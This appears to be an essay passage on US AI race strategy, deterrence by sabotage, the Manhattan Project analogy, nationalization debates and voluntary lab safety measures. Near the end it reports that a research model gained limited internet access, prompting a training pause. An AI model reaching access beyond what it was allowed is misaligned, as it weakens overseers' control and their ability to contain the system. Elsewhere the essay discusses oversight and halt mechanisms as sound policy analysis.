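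Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Guarding against sabotage would take time and effort away from the race. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as a clear reason to intervene.

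Defenders of racing can reply that rivals would not carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who criticize racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, adds that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say this would take months to years. They also argue that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

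China's most likely response is probably somewhere between passivity and war. It could take superintelligence seriously enough to compete for it but not enough to risk a nuclear exchange. It would then have strong reasons to steal models and disrupt data centers, and either could end the United States' lead. The sabotage argument is therefore a reason to think racing is less likely to bring dominance, even if it doesn't show that anyone would bomb a data center.

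Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that the standoff needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. Hammond's air-gapped data centers would be hard to watch or hack. A frightened rival would have only cruder methods, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a mistaken belief about what was happening inside one data center could then lead to a missile strike.

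### Spending a lead on safety

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, name three risks for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI.

At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. One argument is that a race could make war more likely, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Pressure to move fast could also encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, and an AI race would worsen the dispute over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production takes place. A race also makes AI harder to control, because it takes time and money from alignment research and encourages secrecy, and the least cautious developer can then determine the outcome for everyone.

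Supporters of racing have answers to these points. Sarah Kreps, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, has argued that faster progress toward AGI could bring clarity and strengthen strategic stability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of losing control is a reason to race. He wrote that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could "cash in" part of that lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment, and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength.

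A lead gives a country time for safety tests. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China will not strike first and that Washington will care enough about alignment to use the lead to work on it. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The Commission's program also has no rule for when to use a lead for this work.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, probably from late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that safety work would use up little of the American lead. He put US computing power at ten times China's, then estimated the cost of the rules under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest companies to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the tests would cost about $25 million, roughly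 a thousandth of a training run costing tens of billions. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%, and he allowed another 1% for later demands such as outside audits. An extra 1–2% would reduce the tenfold advantage only to about 9.8 times.

Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. If each tenfold increase takes the same time, an extra 2% equals three to six days.

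Chip sales matter far more by his figures. He cited projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, about 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the sale of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Some safety measures could also protect the lead, because securing a data center to contain an AI helps protect it from spies.

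Alexander's estimate covers safety testing but not the months a developer might have to stop if a test showed that its model was unsafe. A six-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead he described, and all of the three-month lead in Raschka's calculation. Alexander set pauses aside because most campaigners want a mutual one, in which neither side would lose its position. He also assumed very expensive training runs, and the same tests would make up a larger share of the cost of a cheaper one. His figures are a good answer to anyone who opposes routine testing for fear of China, but they don't show that a country in a close race could act on the results without falling behind.

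### What each plan would do to the race

Hammond's project would restrain rivalry among American companies but still push capabilities forward. Chinese analysts would have trouble telling whether a closed government site with the most powerful US models was a safety experiment or a bid for dominance.

Sharing the project's alignment results would help. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies to alignment results, because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI.

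The purpose of the Commission's program is to race. Its managers could adopt safety tests, but they could not accept a mutual halt without abandoning the goal Congress had given them. Multiyear contracts and the highest defense priority rating would also make that goal obvious to Beijing. Barnett and Scher, who favor an international halt, rate a racing national project as high-risk for war, loss of control and authoritarian lock-in. They rate it as low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other malicious groups, because a central project can limit who gets the technology. Hammond's project would have the same advantage.

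Talks in 2026 showed that the US and Chinese governments can agree on some AI issues. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

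These agreements address accidents and automated warfare, two of the ways a race could lead to war. They do not limit how fast either country develops AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. The agreements still weaken the argument that a country must race because its rival will never talk. They also suggest that leaders are taking superintelligence more seriously, which makes further agreement easier to imagine but may make a rival's project look more threatening.

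RAND has proposed a strategy called "Freedom of Action" for preparing without committing to a race. As Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*, the United States would work now to keep several courses open by funding safety research, tracking AI development at home and abroad, building tools to verify possible agreements and preparing plans for a crisis. The choice among dominance, joint development with China, a moratorium and other courses would depend on open questions, including how near the danger is, whether countries can restrain themselves and whether any country can gain a decisive advantage. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also reject both racing and restriction as the aim, and give priority to resilience and defenses against an adversary's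 AI-enabled forces.

A government that keeps its options open risks waiting until it no longer has a choice. Clark thinks the United States is mostly accelerating instead, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Parts of Hammond's project would fit RAND's strategy well, because his experiments could show how near the danger is and his testbeds would support the safety research that RAND wants. Under the Commission's program, the United States would bet on gaining a decisive advantage before anyone knew whether a country could gain one.

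## Is the Manhattan Project the right model for government work on AI?

Hammond wanted a government project to make AI safe and the Commission wanted one to build AGI first, but both assumed that the state could do work that companies could not. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) defended that assumption at length. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data center executives.

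### Secrecy, public money and one chain of command

Harris and Harris worry most about theft. They write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, so the United States has no real lead until it secures the labs. American agencies do not spy on American companies, so Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. Most of Harris and Harris's witnesses are anonymous, and readers cannot check the claim about every lab. But they list public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms.

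Some of the remedies would take years, because the United States would have to replace Chinese-made components and redesign data centers so that outsiders couldn't read the signals that leak from the servers. Other fixes are cheap. Harris and Harris describe attacks that could disable a multibillion-dollar facility for six months on a $20,000 budget, and estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A company could pay for that itself, so these attacks are a better argument for security rules than for a national project.

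Like Katzke and Futerman, everyone Harris and Harris consulted thought that a project's energy use would reveal its existence. The project could at best keep its methods and model weights secret.

Harris and Harris would split the project's funding between investors and the government. Investors already pay for more capable models, so they would keep doing so and share the profits from any model that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. This extends Hammond's point about interpretability to a much wider range of work. It lends little support to the Commission's proposal, whose contracts would put public money into computing power that companies are already buying.

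The argument for a single authority starts from the premise that a successful project would concentrate power. Harris and Harris want checks from the beginning. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. Overseers would talk directly to engineers, because government officials complain that company policy teams filter the information officials receive. The project would also need a way to halt development if there were a serious security breach or evidence that nobody could control the system.

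Harris and Harris use the nuclear chain of command as a partial model. An officer with a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while someone with a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything. So the project would need to check the instructions as well as the person giving them.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) treats nuclear command more as a warning. Gibbons compares an American president's power to order a launch alone to the power of Sam Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei to release a model that others might use to harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first, and some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to an official would not remove this danger. Elections and courts restrain officials in ways that they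 do not restrain executives, but they work poorly on a secret program. The Commission left such questions to the executive branch, and Hammond said little about who would oversee the officials in charge.

Most of the energy, defense and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, some of them in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day because they thought AI moved too fast. Hammond had the same doubt in 2025 when he rejected a secret government site. Harris and Harris would have companies build the models and limit the lead department, probably Energy, to supervising the work and overseeing security, control and the chain of command. Their sources considered this far from the wartime program and closer to a heavily guarded public-private partnership.

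### An industry the government did not create

The government started the atomic bomb program and was its only customer. In AI, the main actors, investments and intellectual property are private, as Poneman (2024) pointed out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. He thought governments had already lost the chance to monopolize the technology.

The historian Adam Tooze considers this the main difference between the two cases. In a Financial Times column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic, he calls the Manhattan Project the ideal type of state industrial policy and says that AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, and Wall Street is now heavily involved. In his newsletter post *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) adds a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project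 would not have caused a stock market crash.

That observation complicates Hammond's plan, because if a government's experiments gave it reason to shut AI down, it would now also have to deal with the financial consequences.

The sums have changed just as much. Hammond put the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gave the 2026 capital spending plans of four of the largest technology companies.

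| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Multiple of Hammond's $24 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 9 |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 9 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 7 |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 6 |
| All four | Up to $740 billion | 31 |

At that rate, the four companies spend the cost of the Manhattan Project about every 12 days. Not all of the money goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but the government could no longer transform the race by spending on the scale of Hammond's plan. In 2025, when the industry's infrastructure spending was about $300 billion a year, Harris and Harris calculated that it already equaled almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. A further $24 billion would hardly change how fast the industry acquires computing power, but it could still make a large difference if spent on security and alignment.

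The bomb was also only the start of the spending. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Anyone who wants to race to AGI on the wartime model should include the cost of the rivalry that follows in the budget.

### Where else the comparison misleads

Gibbons points out that the harm from a nuclear weapon is direct, while much of the harm from AI would come after release, when people use a general-purpose model maliciously. AI developers have to decide whether to release each new model to the public. The managers of the Manhattan Project never faced that decision, so developers can't learn from the project how to make it.

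Physicists had also worked out the main principles of fission before the Manhattan Project began, so the remaining work was mostly engineering. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Companies have still made models far more capable, largely by adding computation and improving their methods, so the lack of a theory is a weaker objection to the Commission's plan than to a crash program in alignment, where nobody has a method that more money could scale up. Hammond could answer that this is why he wanted experiments, but then he could not promise results on a wartime schedule.

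ORF's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is a Bad Idea* objects even to versions that aim at safe AI. It argues that a top-down project would shut out young people, minorities and others with a stake in what counts as safe or fair. Officials could consult these groups about rules for products, but it is harder to see how they could consult them about experiments in a secured laboratory.

Nuclear history is still useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that apply it to AI problems ranging from international agreements to domestic safety regulation, and concludes that analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. Inspection and chains of command are easier to borrow than the Manhattan Project as a whole, because a government can adapt them without first taking over the industry.

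### Gradual control instead of a takeover

Some AI governance researchers expect the government to extend its control step by step, a process they call "soft nationalization". The government might begin with contracts and reporting rules, then station inspectors in laboratories, require approval for large training runs or appoint directors to company boards. Full ownership would be a last resort, because frontier AI teams are deeply integrated into some of the world's largest companies and seizing them would be very difficult, both legally and financially. Officials could probably get the security they wanted with less control.

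Events in 2026 partly fit this prediction. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Weeks earlier, he had backed out of signing another order that was reportedly stronger.

In February, the Pentagon had taken a harsher approach, giving Anthropic a deadline to drop its restrictions on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Officials said they did not intend such uses but required access for "all lawful purposes". They threatened to cancel a contract worth up to $200 million and to invoke the Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era law that also underlies DX ratings. In *What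 the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the legality of using the act would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and that ambiguities in the law helped both sides.

Hammond wanted the government to compel companies to be more careful, but here officials threatened to compel a company to remove limits it had set for itself. A strong legal power over AI companies would pass to later administrations, including those that care little about safety.

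Public ownership of AI companies became a political issue that summer. On June 5 Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, giving Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards. Lichtenberg also reported that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months.

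David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. Lichtenberg said a public investment might amount to a bailout, because OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The idea may have been less unusual than it sounded, since the Cato Institute counted roughly 20 private companies in which the administration already held stakes.

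The argument continued into the autumn. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the proposals as the latest of many calls to centralize control of powerful new technologies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) replied in effect that the United States has a long history of fostering technology for the public good, and that public ownership could serve democratic values instead of profit. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

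Much of this debate is about who gets the money and the votes. A government that owned half of a company could influence its choices, but it would still need rules about which experiments to isolate and when to stop. It would also lose money if a safety halt lowered the share price. Public ownership could therefore make Hammond's project harder to run as he intended.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching a different program, the Genesis Mission, to speed up scientific discovery with AI. He described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads the program and is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data in a shared platform, with help from other agencies, universities and companies.

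The order did not come with a budget, since only Congress can appropriate money. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for early work, a little over 1% of Hammond's figure for the Manhattan Project. Amazon alone had pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers. A South China Morning Post (2025) commentary cited that pledge, called the wartime comparison misleading, and described the government as a tenant of private firms.

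CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* finds it telling that Trump chose a bomb program as his model rather than Apollo or the Human Genome Project. China-US Focus doubts that government agencies, universities and technology giants will readily share their core data and intellectual property.

The goal of Genesis is better science, and nobody running it has orders to acquire AGI, so it is not the Commission's plan. Its platform resembles the cloud service that Hammond wanted for training models on the government's own data. But Genesis is not his plan either, because it does not put the largest private training runs under official supervision or make rival companies work together on alignment.

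### What companies now do voluntarily

The companies now perform several of the other functions in Hammond's plan. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Removing live internet access is a step toward Hammond's air-gapped data centers, but a system without it may still be physically connected to other networks.

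AI companies have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR and three other organizations as embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

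These arrangements chiefly lack compulsion. The companies chose the evaluators, agreed the terms and can end the arrangements, and a competitor can decline to do the same. Hammond would have made participation compulsory. The California and New York safety laws do not require developers to train models offline or let outsiders work inside their companies.

Companies can revise voluntary measures quickly, which is one advantage over Hammond's plan because its tiers relied on a computing threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of them had advanced the frontier. A Red tier that began at 10^26 operations, the line California's SB 53 uses for a frontier model, would have missed these models.

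Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues had estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. If that rate held for the three and a half years after Hammond's proposal, a developer would need only about one five-hundredth of the computation to reach the same capability. To cover the same capabilities, a limit of 10^26 operations would have had to fall to about 2 × 10^23, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and officials would be supervising a great many small projects.

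Hammond expected the threshold to come down, but probably not that far. Officials would also struggle to enforce any threshold using outside estimates, since Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. Mandatory disclosure would solve that problem. Computation would remain a useful warning sign, because Kaplan still considered it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tests of what a model can do would track the danger better, but Hammond's tiers were supposed to determine where training took place, and developers have nothing to test before training starts. Officials could test a model at intervals during training and move the work to a secure site if the results passed a set limit. This would work only if the model had not already become dangerous at the less secure site.
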